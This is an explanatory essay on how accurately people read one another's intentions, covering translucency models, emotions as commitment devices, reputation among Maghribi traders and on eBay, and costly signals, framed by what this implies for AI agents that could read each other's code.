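# How well people read one another's intentions, and what that implies for AI agents

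## What it means to read another person's intentions

People usually cannot see what others intend to do. A lender, a business partner or a stranger asking for directions at night has to guess from faces, voices, past behaviour and circumstances, and then act on the guess. Psychologists have spent decades measuring how accurate such guesses are, and economists and philosophers have argued for about as long over whether cooperation requires them to be accurate.

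An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues tasks by taking actions, could in principle try to learn another agent's intentions by reading its code, or the text in which many agents reason before they act. It could then decide whether to deal with that agent. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that programs can be fully transparent to one another "in a way humans cannot", and can therefore cooperate where classical game theory predicts that they will not. He says people have only partial access to each other, through tone of voice, body language and facial expression, and use contracts, treaties and audits to make their commitments believable. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) write in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that agents can read each other's code "in theory", but that the idea has yet to find practical applications.

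The claim needs a measured human baseline, because the benefit of transparency between machines depends on how partial "partial access" is. If people read each other's intentions correctly nineteen times in twenty, transparency between machines would add little. If people do barely better than guessing and cooperate anyway, their cooperation must depend largely on something other than reading intentions, and it is unclear how much reading code would add.

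### Five things one might read

"Reading someone" covers several different feats. Suppose a man asks a colleague to lend him £200 until Friday because his boiler has broken. She might try to read:

- whether his statement is true (has the boiler broken?)
- his present emotion (is he embarrassed?)
- a passing thought (perhaps "she'll agree if I mention the children")
- his intention to act (does he mean to pay on Friday?)
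- his lasting disposition (is he someone who pays people back?)

A person can read some things about another correctly and others wrongly. If a man asks a colleague to lend him £200 for a broken boiler and promises to repay her on Friday, his embarrassment may be obvious. But it tells her almost nothing about whether the boiler is broken, because an honest man who hates borrowing and a liar who fears discovery can look equally uncomfortable. Or he may sincerely intend to repay her but be hopeless with money, in which case she reads his intention correctly and still loses the £200. A deadpan colleague who has repaid every debt for ten years has a readable disposition, even if nobody ever knows what he is thinking.

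Scoring a guess requires knowing the right answer, and each of the five needs a different way of finding it. To check the statement, a researcher can send a plumber to look at the boiler. Strictly, though, research on lying is about whether the speaker believes what he says, so a man who misread the pilot light is wrong about his boiler but isn't lying. To check the emotion, the researcher has to rely on what the man reports feeling, or on a situation likely to produce the feeling. Only the man himself can report a passing thought, so psychologists film a conversation, ask him afterwards what he was thinking at particular moments, and compare his answers with an observer's guesses. They call the degree of match empathic accuracy. Whether he pays on Friday tests the intention, though imperfectly, because people change their minds. Testing the disposition requires observing what he does over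 many Fridays.

So a result about one of these objects may not hold for another. Someone who names emotions well from photographs may not predict repayment well, and the only way to find out is to test their predictions of repayment.

### Opaque, translucent and transparent

Legibility is how accurately one party can infer another's intentions, dispositions or inner states from what it can observe. Others can read a transparent person without error, a translucent person better than chance but with mistakes, and an opaque person not at all.

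Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher David Gauthier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025), Gauthier's fully transparent player has intentions that others can see completely. Nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but we often predict each other successfully, which suggests that we are at least translucent. The entry adds that firms and countries may be more transparent than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

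The word "translucent," though, applies both to someone whom strangers read correctly 51 times in 100 and to someone whom they read correctly 99 times in 100. Most of the disagreement about human cooperation falls within that range, so the numbers matter more than the label.

### Cues, signals and costly signals

An observer infers a person's intentions from cues, which are observable features that carry information about the person, whether or not anyone means them to, such as muddy boots or a yawn. A signal is a feature or act that someone produces in order to change what others believe, such as a uniform or the words "you can trust me". A tremor in the voice is only a cue unless the speaker puts it on, as an actor might, in which case it is also a signal.

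Biologists distinguish signals from cues by their evolutionary history. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science quotes a definition by John Maynard Smith and David Harper that says a signal works because the receiver's response has also evolved. This excludes features that have a useful effect by accident. The encyclopedia suggests that the definition could be revised to include learned or deliberate signals, which matter most between people. ethology.eu's *Signal and Cue* adds a condition about honesty, that the exchange must benefit both sides more often than not. Otherwise, senders would stop sending and receivers would stop responding. For example, if smiles almost always meant nothing, people would soon stop being persuaded by them.

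A costly signal is believable because a dishonest sender would lose more by faking it than he would gain. Suppose a used-car dealer can charge £1,000 more for a car by offering a two-year warranty, and expects to spend £100 on repairs if the car is sound and £1,500 if it is not. He gains £900 by offering the warranty on a sound car but loses £500 by offering it on a bad one, so he offers it only on sound cars. The buyer can therefore learn something about the car from the offer, without studying the dealer's face. Expense alone doesn't make a signal believable. A good suit costs an honest dealer and a crook the same, and if both would earn back the price, the buyer can't use the suit to tell them apart.

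### A game for testing the idea

Theorists usually put the problem of trust in the form of the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game played once in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a homely version. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one; Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Each must decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hand over a cap or keep it. Let your own cap be worth 1 point to you and the other person's cap be worth 2. The payoffs, Bill's first, are then:

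| | Rose gives (cooperates) | Rose keeps (defects) |
|---|---|---|
| **Bill gives (cooperates)** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Bill keeps (defects)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose and Bill both give (cooperate), each gets 2. If both keep (defect), each gets 1. If only one keeps, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Bill therefore does better by keeping, whether Rose gives (3 instead of 2) or keeps (1 instead of 0). The same is true for Rose, so if both follow this reasoning, each gets 1 when they could have had 2.

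Being able to read Rose's intentions would not directly give Bill a reason to cooperate. If he could see with certainty that she was about to hand over her cap, he would still gain a point by keeping his own. His incentives change when Rose can read him and acts on what she reads. Suppose she is a conditional cooperator, a player who cooperates with those she believes are cooperators and defects against the rest. If she sees that Bill plans to cheat, she will keep her cap.

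Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, work out how much. In the standard theory players are opaque in a precise sense: if one of them switches from cooperating to defecting, the other's choice stays as it was. Capraro and Halpern suppose instead that a player who means to cooperate, and considers switching, believes that the other will detect the switch with probability α and defect in response. Let β be the probability he otherwise gives to the other player cooperating. With the cap payoffs:

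- Cooperating earns 2β on average (2 if the other cooperates, nothing if not).
- Defecting earns 1 if the other detects it. If not, it earns 3 with probability β and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + 2β. Together that makes 1 + 2β(1 − α).

Cooperating is better when αβ is greater than ½. Their general condition is αβb > c, where c is the cost of cooperating and b is the benefit to the other player; here c = 1 and b = 2. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of the other's goodwill should therefore cooperate only if he thinks his own chance of being found out is above 62.5 per cent. Someone who is at most 50 per cent sure should defect even if detection is certain.

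In this model, α is a belief, and it may be wrong. Capraro and Halpern cite experiments by Gilovich and colleagues in which liars overestimated how detectable their lies were, and people thought their disgust showed more than it did. So people could cooperate because they feel readable, even if they aren't very readable. The model also allows observers to miss a defector but not to mistake a cooperator for one, though real observers make both mistakes.

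The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty about fully transparent players. Even if Rose sees that Bill intends to give, he might gain by changing his mind at the last moment, so she can rely on his intention only if something keeps him to it. The entry finds Peter Danielson's use of conditional strategies more convincing. He treats them as algorithms that define a kind of player, which makes them closer to dispositions than to momentary plans. This is a large part of the appeal of source code, because code that an agent cannot alter before it acts would show how the agent responds to a whole range of opponents, which human faces may not show.

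### How to score accuracy

Studies of legibility report their results in three main ways, and a reader who cannot convert between them will be far more impressed by some results than by others without good reason.

The simplest measure of accuracy is the percentage of correct judgements, which has to be compared with the score expected from guessing. That score is 50 per cent when there are two equally common answers and about 17 per cent when there are six emotions to choose from, so getting 50 per cent right is poor in the first test and good in the second. The number of judgements matters too. Someone tossing a coin will get 54 or more right out of 100 about one time in four. Strangers judging lies average roughly 54 per cent, and across 10,000 judgements that score is almost certainly not luck, though it is only four more correct answers per hundred than guessing would give.

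When people differ by degree, researchers prefer to measure accuracy with a correlation. They might ask observers to rate strangers' trustworthiness from 1 to 7 and compare the ratings with how much money each stranger later returned. A correlation of 0 means the ratings have no linear relationship with the amounts returned, and 1 means the two rise together in a perfect straight line.

The standardised difference measures how much a cue differs between liars and truth-tellers, not how well an observer tells them apart. If liars pause six times a minute on average and truth-tellers five, and people within each group typically vary by five pauses, the difference is one fifth of that spread, or 0.2, and the two groups overlap almost completely.

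The table below compares the measures for a population that is half cooperators and half defectors, with an observer who errs equally often on each. The third column gives the standardised difference that a single cue would need if its values followed a bell curve in both groups and the observer used it as well as possible. The last column drops the assumption of equal halves.

| Correct judgements | Correlation of guess with truth | Standardised difference needed | Chance that a suspected defector is one, if 1 person in 20 defects |
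|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 0.08 | 0.2 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 69% | 0.38 | 1.0 | 10% |
| 84% | 0.68 | 2.0 | 22% |

The figures in the last column are so low because of the base rate, which is how common something is in the population being judged. If the observer who is right 60 per cent of the time meets 1,000 people, of whom 50 will defect, she correctly suspects 30 of the 50 but also suspects 380 of the 950 who would have cooperated. This means 380 of her 410 suspects are innocent. A colleague who trusted everybody would judge 950 of the 1,000 people correctly, compared with her 600.

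Many laboratory studies show observers equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers. This makes chance easy to calculate, but the proportion of lies may be very different in everyday life. That proportion affects the accuracy of an observer who tends to favour one answer. Someone who believes 70 of 100 true statements and 60 of 100 lies scores 55 per cent in a balanced test. If only one statement in twenty were a lie, she would score about 68 per cent with the same ability to tell the two apart. Careful studies therefore report accuracy on truths and lies separately, or use a measure that corrects for the tendency to favour one answer.

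### Four views of what cooperation rests on

Cooperation does not depend only on how accurately people read one another's intentions, because they also have other ways to keep each other honest. *Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2024) lists two: other people's judgements, which deter defection through punishment and lost reputation, and shame and guilt, which deter it from within. Theorists disagree about how much each kind of mechanism contributes.

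Some argue that people show enough of their intentions in their face, voice and manner for cooperators to recognise one another. Others think cooperators recognise one another through records of past conduct and costly signals. A third view is that roles, norms and incentives make people such as bus drivers and bank clerks predictable, whatever they privately want. Still others argue that some institutions, such as the secret ballot, depend on people being unable to fully read one another's intentions.

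## The view that people show enough of their intentions to sustain cooperation

The argument that visible intentions sustain cooperation starts from the fact that people can gain by breaking promises. Suppose a woman could put £300 into a partner's venture, where it would grow to £600, and he promises to hand back £400. If he did, she would gain £100 and he would gain £200. But once he holds the £600, he does better by keeping all of it. If she expects that, she won't invest, so his freedom to break the promise leaves him £200 worse off.

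The economist Thomas Schelling analysed ways of deliberately giving up the freedom to change one's mind. Reed and DeScioli (2017), in *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, illustrate his idea with a general who burns the bridges behind his army, so that the enemy knows he can't retreat, and a merchant who signs a contract under which the law will punish him if he defaults. Both use a commitment device, which prevents or penalises a later change of mind. Their other example is a house seller who flies into a rage at a low offer and storms out. He may get a better price than a calm seller would, because the buyer believes the seller would rather lose the sale than give in. The seller's temper acts as his commitment device, but it helps him only if the buyer can see that it is real.

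### Emotions as commitment devices

Two economists turned Schelling's analysis into a theory of emotions. Jack Hirshleifer's *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987) proposed that emotions make threats and promises credible. Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, asked whether a selfish person would choose to have a conscience if he could. His example is blushing. A blush that gives away a lie is embarrassing, but people who know that a man blushes when he lies have a reason to trust him when he doesn't blush.

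Frank extended the argument in *Passions within Reason* (1988). *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, a review of the book by Collins (2012), explains that guilt stops people from cheating when cold calculation favours it, and anger drives them to punish cheats even when they lose more than they gain by it. Love works similarly. An article in Prospect describes a female animal that does best by finding another male when her mate is wounded. Human emotions prevent people from deserting a wounded partner, which keeps marriages together in bad times and benefits both partners in the long run.

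Suppose that in the cap game, guilt takes 1.5 points from Bill whenever he keeps his cap and Rose gives hers. Cheating her is then worth 1.5 to him instead of 3, and giving is worth 2, so he prefers to give if she does. If she keeps her cap, though, he gets nothing by giving and 1 by keeping. He should therefore give only if he is more than two-thirds sure that she will give hers. A conscience benefits only people who can find others with consciences, which is why Frank's argument requires emotions to be visible as well as binding.

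Besides reading faces, people can notice how someone decides whether to help. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, in *Cooperate without looking*, model people who can see whether someone checks the cost of a good deed before doing it. A friend who asks how long a house move will take before agreeing to help may well refuse if it will take all weekend, so someone who agrees without asking is more dependable when the cost is high. In their model, evolution can favour people who don't check the cost, and they suggest that this helps explain why people admire principle and fall in love.

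### How much scrutiny honest people can afford

Frank's 1987 model has two kinds of people, cooperators and defectors. Cooperators can pay to find out which kind a possible partner is. Let the payoffs be those of the cap game (3 for cheating a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being cheated) and let scrutiny cost half a point. If h is the share of cooperators in the population, a cooperator has two options:

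- If she checks, she pairs with another cooperator and gets 2 − 0.5 = 1.5.
- If she takes whoever comes along, she gets 2 with probability h and nothing otherwise, which averages 2h.

Cooperators do better by checking when 1.5 exceeds 2h, which is when they make up less than 75 per cent of the population. Below that share, they check and deal only with each other. They get 1.5, while defectors can deal only with other defectors and get 1, so cooperators become more common. Above 75 per cent, cooperators stop checking, so defectors can exploit them again. Defectors then average 1 + 2h, one point more than cooperators, and become more common. The share of cooperators therefore settles at 75 per cent.

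This explains why honest and dishonest people might coexist indefinitely. If almost everyone were honest, nobody would bother to check, and cheats would thrive. The share of cooperators also depends on how much scrutiny reduces their payoff. If it took off only 0.2 points, cooperators would settle at 90 per cent. Living Economics' *The Evolution of Defectors and Cooperators*, a summary of Frank's argument, describes the same relationship, in which there are more defectors when people must give up more to detect character. At these payoffs, if scrutiny takes off more than 1 point, cooperators who check end up with less than defectors get from one another, and cooperation dies out.

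The calculation assumes that checking is completely reliable, and the model depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose half the population cooperates and a check is right only 60 per cent of the time. Then 60 per cent of the people who pass will be cooperators, up from 50 per cent without checking. That improvement is worth 0.2 points, less than the 0.5 points the check costs. Even if one payment covers any number of candidates, a check that is right less than about 74 per cent of the time isn't worth buying at any mix of cooperators and defectors.

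### How accurate the reading must be

David Gauthier allowed from the start for people misreading one another. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he asked whether conditional cooperators do better than people who always defect when people meet at random and are translucent, meaning that others can read their intentions only imperfectly. Let r be the conditional cooperators' share of the population. Let p be the chance that two of them recognise each other when they meet, and so both cooperate. Let q be the chance that a defector exploits a conditional cooperator when they meet. In every other case both players defect and get 1.

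- A conditional cooperator gains 1 point over that baseline with probability rp, and loses 1 with probability (1 − r)q. She averages 1 + rp − (1 − r)q.
- A defector gains 2 points over the baseline with probability rq. He averages 1 + 2rq.

She does better if rp is greater than (1 − r)q + 2rq, which simplifies to (1 + r)q. Dividing both sides by rq gives the condition:

p/q > 1 + 1/r

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they must recognise each other more than three times as often as defectors exploit them.

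To express this condition as a required accuracy, suppose that each person identifies another's type correctly with probability a. Two conditional cooperators recognise each other with probability a². For Gauthier, exploitation occurs when the cooperator misreads the defector and the defector reads the cooperator correctly, which has probability a(1 − a). So p/q is a/(1 − a), and the condition becomes a > (1 + r)/(1 + 2r). When r is 0.5, accuracy must exceed 75 per cent. As r approaches 1, the requirement falls towards its lower limit of 67 per cent.

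Some of the model's simplifications don't change the threshold. A defector who misreads a cooperator will still defect, and one conditional cooperator may recognise another who fails to recognise her. With those cases included, conditional cooperators average a + r and defectors average 1 + 2r(1 − a), which gives the same threshold. Other simplifications could matter a good deal. The model assumes that reading others takes no effort, that everyone is equally good at it and equally easy to read, that errors are independent, and that nobody can choose partners or learn to hide their intentions.

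The payoffs matter too. In the cap game a gift is worth twice as much to the receiver as it costs the giver. Many favours have a better ratio, such as giving a stranger directions. If the ratio is k, the same algebra gives a > (1 + (k − 1)r)/(1 + 2(k − 1)r), and the accuracy required is:

| Share of conditional cooperators | Benefit is 2 times the cost | Benefit is 5 times the cost | Benefit is 10 times the cost |
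|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 76% |
| 20% | 86% | 69% | 61% |
| 50% | 75% | 60% | 55% |
| Nearly 100% | 67% | 56% | 53% |

The view that visible intentions sustain cooperation is strongest under the conditions at the bottom right of this table. When helpers give up little, recipients gain a lot, and most people are already willing to help those who would help them, observers need to be only slightly more accurate than chance. They need to be far more accurate when cheaters gain a lot or cooperators are rare. Visible intentions therefore better explain how cooperation survives than how it began.

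### Players who expect others to see through them

Frank and Gauthier sort people into types, whereas Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, keep the ordinary rational player and change what he believes. A translucent Bill believes that if he switched from giving his cap to keeping it, Rose might switch too. Halpern and Pass find that translucent players can reach much more efficient outcomes than opaque players can. They also work out which strategies are possible when everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would stay rational even if he switched, and so on.

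Capraro and Halpern use this framework to explain why people cooperate in laboratory games. Their condition for cooperating is αβb > c, where α is a player's belief that the other would detect a switch, β is his belief that she will otherwise cooperate, b is the benefit and c is the cost. In the cap game αβ must exceed a half, but if the benefit is ten times the cost it need only exceed a tenth. The condition therefore implies that people should cooperate more as the benefit grows, which they do. In one experiment that Capraro and Halpern cite, cooperation came close to 80 per cent when the benefit was ten times the cost.

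The framework also fits two odder results. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to put into a common pot, which grows and is then shared equally. If each pound contributed returns 50p to every member, a member of a group of four should contribute if αβ is at least a third. In a group of eleven, a tenth is enough, because more people might notice her holding back and do the same. Experiments do find more cooperation in larger groups. Capraro and Halpern also cite Shafir and Tversky, who found that about 90 per cent of players defected when they knew the other's choice, but only 63 per cent did when they didn't. A player who knows the other has already chosen has no reason to worry that his own plans will show.

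One difficulty is that players in these experiments are usually anonymous and sit at computers, so they can't see one another's reactions. Capraro and Halpern reply that people learn to expect some translucency in everyday life and bring that expectation into the laboratory, where it is arguably inappropriate. They point to studies in which pictures of watching eyes made people give more or drop less litter, perhaps because the eyes made them feel more visible. That is a reasonable guess, but they had no measurement of α, and they list measuring it among the most important things left to do. They also found that a rival theory by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, explains the same regularities in these games. They think several factors probably contribute. Because α is only a belief, their explanation gives limited support to the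 view that people really are readable.

### Leaking how one decides

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm*, on the blog Minding Our Way, that people constantly reveal how they make decisions. The title refers to Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment in which a predictor fills a closed box with money only if it expects the player to take that box alone and leave a second, smaller prize. Players who take both prizes because the contents are already fixed when they choose find the box empty. Soares thinks everyday life is full of weaker versions of this problem, because people form first impressions almost instantly, read expressions that others cannot control, and act on what they infer.

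He gives the example of a job candidate who can act boldly or timidly. If the candidate looks confident when he arrives, he gets the job, worth $100,000, however he then behaves. If he looks shy, timidity gets him nothing and boldness gets him laughed at, which costs him $10. Once the interview starts, timidity looks like the safer choice, since it may save him $10 and can't lose him the job. But how a candidate looks when he arrives depends on how he is going to act, so one who has settled on boldness looks confident and gets the job, while one who is going to be timid looks shy and gets nothing.

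Soares concedes that con men often seem trustworthy and that honest shy people may not, but he says the signs only have to correlate with the truth. A weak correlation is enough in his interview example, but not in the cap game. If a candidate's manner matched his plans 51 per cent of the time, planning to be bold would be worth about $51,000 on average and planning to be timid $49,000. In the cap game, if Rose gives her cap only when she reads Bill as a giver, and she is right 51 per cent of the time, he averages 1.02 points by giving and 1.98 by keeping. She would have to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for him to do better by giving. A weak correlation can therefore make someone's character affect how others treat him without making honesty the better policy.

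Much of what Soares describes also involves people who already know each other rather than strangers. When he worked at Google, he pitched projects differently to each team lead, based on what he knew appealed to them. He observes that people seldom hire someone or take on a housemate before getting to know them. These are good examples of prediction, but they rely largely on information from past dealings.

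### People who fake the signs

If people prefer to deal with those who look trustworthy, dishonest people will want to look trustworthy too. In a population where nearly everyone cooperates with anyone who looks honest, a perfect mimic gets 3 points from each meeting, while an honest person gets 2. Mimics would multiply until looking honest no longer indicated honesty. To prevent this, faking the look would have to reduce a mimic's score by more than the extra point he gains.

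Collins reports Frank's answer that emotions are hard to fake. If they were easy to copy, people would have stopped relying on them, and copying them would no longer bring any advantage. Collins isn't fully persuaded, because faking emotion seems to him to have few drawbacks and many psychopaths appear trustworthy. He considers whether fakers stay rare because they gain little, but then it is odd that people trust emotional signs so much. Or perhaps people catch fakers too often, and even one successful deception ruins their later opportunities. In that case, reputation does much to sustain cooperation, and facial expressions do less.

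The economist Ken Binmore is harsher. In *Why do people cooperate?* (2006), he says that game theorists use the name "Transparent Disposition Fallacy" for the idea that people can reliably show their strategic dispositions. He notes that Charles Darwin considered the idea at length and rejected it, and says that any newspaper has plenty of stories of successful deceit.

Newspapers are weak evidence of how often people misjudge each other, because they report frauds and ignore the far larger number of ordinary transactions. Frank's model also predicts plenty of fraud, since defectors make up a quarter of the population in the example above. The objection does show that Frank cannot take the reliability of emotional signs for granted. Faking them must be hard enough, for enough people, to keep accuracy above the thresholds. Whether it is that hard is a question for experiments, such as those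 in which Reed and DeScioli found that players who smiled more were more likely to cooperate.

### Whether the game theory is sound

Binmore's other objection is logical, and Ross and Dumouchel (2004) endorse it in *Emotions as strategic signals*. They argue that Frank's theory commits him to what Gauthier called constrained maximization, the policy of cooperating with those who share the policy. They say that games that allow this policy make no consistent mathematical sense.

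In the cap game, if Bill's decision to keep his cap causes Rose to keep hers, he no longer faces the choice that the table of payoffs describes. On this account, Gauthier has solved an easier game instead of the original dilemma.

There are two ways to answer, though neither deals with mimics. One is to stop treating the disposition as something a player chooses. If conditional cooperators and defectors are kinds of people, as in the derivation above, then ordinary arithmetic is enough to work out which kind earns more. The other is to specify what players believe would happen if they switched, as Halpern and Pass later did. Their framework is about beliefs and doesn't support Gauthier's claim that it is rational to adopt a disposition, but it does show that one can reason consistently about players who expect others to detect their choices.

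Ross and Dumouchel think that Frank noticed something real but described it badly. They regard emotions as social signals that depend on shared conventions, rather than as inner states. They argue that these signals can work as commitment devices in assurance games, but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if the other will, so each only needs to be sure that the other will cooperate. Bill and Rose are in an assurance game if each would lose 1.5 points to guilt by cheating. Frank's position and theirs are therefore closer than the language on either side suggests. If guilt is counted in the payoffs, guilt-prone people who recognize each other as guilt-prone are not in a prisoner's dilemma, and facial expressions are how they recognize each other.

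### Cooperation where there is nothing to read

The remaining objection is that people cooperate even when they have no chance to read each other. According to Binmore, somewhat more than half of laboratory subjects cooperate the first time they play the prisoner's dilemma. He thinks the game triggers a habit that suits ordinary life, where people deal with each other repeatedly and can punish a cheat later. When subjects keep playing games about contributing to a common good, with new opponents each time, about 90 per cent end up contributing nothing. This decline is harder to reconcile with the view that people cooperate out of a fixed conscience than with Capraro and Halpern's view, since players might be learning that nobody in the laboratory can detect their intentions.

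Andrew Delton and colleagues offered a related explanation in 2011, that people cooperate because they can never be certain that a meeting is the last. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive?* illustrates the puzzle with a traveller who tips a waiter in a foreign restaurant he never plans to visit again. Delton and colleagues would say that a mind built for repeated meetings should err towards generosity, because mistaking a lasting relationship for a single meeting is worse than the opposite mistake.

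In the cap game, mistaking a repeated encounter for a single one can lose a player far more points than the opposite mistake. Suppose Rose gives her cap each time until Bill cheats her, then keeps it for good. If they meet only once, Bill gets 2 points by giving and 3 by cheating. If they meet ten times, he gets 20 points by giving every time, but 12 by cheating at the start and keeping his cap from then on. He should give even if he is 88 per cent sure that he will never see her again, and he can work this out without reading her face.

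This explanation also has problems. If partners forgive a bad start, Bill could keep his cap the first time and begin cooperating only when they meet again. People also respond to the odds of meeting again. In experiments by Pedro Dal Bó, subjects cooperated more when a game was more likely to continue.

*What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* presents a similar account, in which people give to strangers to avoid alienating someone who might become a valuable partner. It cites evidence that people give less when they have stronger cues that their choice is private. But both sides would expect this, since privacy makes people feel less visible and also makes meanness less likely to lose them a future partner. A better test would vary what players can see of each other while keeping the chance of meeting again the same. If Frank is right, players who can see and talk to each other should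 not only cooperate more often but also choose to cooperate with the people who turn out to deserve it.

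## The view that records and costly signals do the work

Someone who pays a stranger $15 online for a box of old postcards can't see his face or hear his voice, but she may be able to see that 2,000 earlier buyers were happy with what he sent them. On this view, most trust between strangers works similarly. People find out what someone has done before, or watch him do something that wouldn't be worthwhile for a cheat, without needing to know what he is thinking.

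### How often people must know the record

Reputation is information about a party's past conduct that reaches people who did not witness it. It can support cooperation even between people who meet only once. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* describes how one person helps another, and a third person hears about it and later helps the first. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity, and *Stern-Judging* credits Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund with the evolutionary model of it. Their best-known condition for cooperation is that the chance of knowing another person's record must exceed the cost of helping divided by the benefit.

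Suppose a favour costs the giver £10 and is worth £50 to the receiver. Cooperators help everyone except people they know to be cheats, and they know any given person's record with probability q. The payoffs in *Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* then work out as follows when nearly everyone cooperates:

- A cooperator receives £50 and gives £10, so she gains £40.
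- A cheat receives £50 from anyone who hasn't heard about him, which averages £50 × (1 − q).

Cheating earns less than cooperating if q is above 0.2, which is 10 divided by 50. A cheat averages £35 if people know three records in ten, which is less than a cooperator earns, and £45 if they know only one in ten, which is more. In the cap game, where a gift is worth only twice what it costs, people would have to know more than half of all records for cheating to earn less.

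Cooperation is harder to start than to sustain. With the same £10 favours, if people know 30 per cent of records, cooperators do better than cheats only when they already make up more than 58 per cent of the population. If people know 60 per cent of records, 17 per cent is enough. So reputation, like visible intentions, better explains how cooperation survives than how it began. Reputation does have one advantage over reading faces, because in this model a cooperator who lacks information will help some cheats but never turn away another cooperator by mistake.

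In practice, the people who judge others may lack information too, as Nakamura and Masuda (2011) point out in *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation*. If Anna refuses to help a known cheat, an onlooker who has never heard of him may think badly of her and refuse to help her later. Someone else may then think badly of the onlooker. According to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, such disagreements can cascade until people stop cooperating altogether. For records to sustain cooperation, people therefore need to agree about them as well as know them.

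### Letters and gossip

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents overseas who could easily have stolen them. In *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, Greif (1993) uses a game-theoretic model and historical records to argue that the traders formed a coalition that shared information about agents, which made a good reputation worth keeping. The evidence in his earlier *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989) comes from the geniza documents, a collection of old papers that survived in Cairo.

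A coalition can deter far more theft than a single merchant can. Suppose an agent earns 10 dinars a year from each of eight merchants, and could steal 60 dinars from one of them. His lost income would take six years to match what he stole if only the victim stopped employing him, but nine months if all eight did. The other seven also have a selfish reason to drop him, because an agent with little future business to protect is more likely to steal again.

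Reason's *Trading on Reputation* describes a letter from Sumhun ben Da'ud, a Tunisian trader staying in Sicily, to an associate in Egypt who had not paid two creditors as Sumhun had asked. The creditors were now condemning Sumhun in letters to people all over the Mediterranean, and he complained that his reputation was being ruined. The letter shows that news travelled, that traders feared it, and that a man's reputation could suffer because someone else had failed to pay.

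Historians disagree about how much the coalition did. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the Maghribis combined reputation with legal enforcement, much as European merchants did, and that none of Greif's examples shows a coalition at work. Greif rejects this in *The Maghribi traders*, though he says he has always accepted that the Maghribis used courts for various purposes. By his count, the documents reflect thousands of dealings between merchants and agents, but fewer than six court papers may concern disputes between them. That is good evidence that lawsuits were rare, but weaker evidence that courts didn't matter, since people also behave well to avoid being sued. Both sides agree that reputation mattered, but they differ on whether a cheat lost the business of a whole community or only that of his victim and the victim's associates.

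Gossip can spread reputations much as the merchants' letters did. In *Gossip in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2019) had 240 people play linked games. One player divided some money with a second, who in some cases could send an evaluation of the first player to a third. The third then decided whether to trust the first in another game. This design can separate gossip's effect on the first player, who may be more generous because he fears it, from its effect on the third, who may use it to decide whom to trust. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* reports that laboratory studies have found that people do pass on news of who cooperated, and that this affects reputations in ways that make cooperation possible.

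### What a good name is worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran the first randomised field experiment on an online reputation system. One of them, John Swanson, was an established postcard dealer with a net score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He prepared matching pairs of lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name and the other under one of seven new names with no history. Buyers got the same quality of goods and service either way.

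Across 198 pairs, the dealer sold 63 per cent of the lots listed under his established name and 56 per cent of those listed under new names. Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 per cent more when he used the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent range from slightly below zero to about 19 per cent. Some of the premium may come from buyers who already knew the dealer. People who had left him feedback before the experiment accounted for 24 per cent of the bidding under his established name and 11 per cent under the new ones.

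A good record probably earned the seller a little more per sale, which could add up to a lot over thousands of sales. Resnick and colleagues also cite laboratory games by Bolton and colleagues in which players were more trusting and more trustworthy when they were shown each other's past conduct. Trust and trustworthiness were still lower than when the same people dealt with each other repeatedly, so records seem to be a partial substitute for knowing someone.

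### Signals that a cheat can't afford

A newcomer has no record but may be able to send a costly signal. The economist Michael Spence and the biologist Amotz Zahavi developed this idea separately in the 1970s, Spence to explain why employers value qualifications and Zahavi to explain displays such as the peacock's tail.

Suppose being trusted is worth 3 points to anyone, and sending a certain signal takes 1 point from an honest person and 4 from a cheat. An honest person who sends it gains 2 points overall, while a cheat who sends it loses 1. Only honest people will send it, so observers can trust whoever does.

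Zahavi thought the waste itself kept signals honest, because only a strong peacock can survive while dragging a heavy tail. Dustin Penn and Szabolcs Számadó argue that he was wrong, and that signals stay honest because cheats would lose by sending them. In the example, the signal would still work if an honest person gave up nothing to send it, because a cheat would still end up a point worse off. If both had to give up 2 points, observers would learn no more from it than from a car dealer's good suit. Emotional expressions could keep cheats out without any waste if they are as hard to fake as Frank believes.

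The correction suggests that people can establish trust with much less sacrifice. If a liar expects a heavy fine, an honest person can make a believable promise without giving anything up.

### Communes

*Why aren't we all hutterites?* discusses William Irons's theory that religious behaviour is a "hard-to-fake" sign of commitment. A believer may find two hours of daily prayer worthwhile, but someone who came for the free meals will probably find it unbearable. A commune that demands a lot of prayer should therefore have fewer idlers and last longer.

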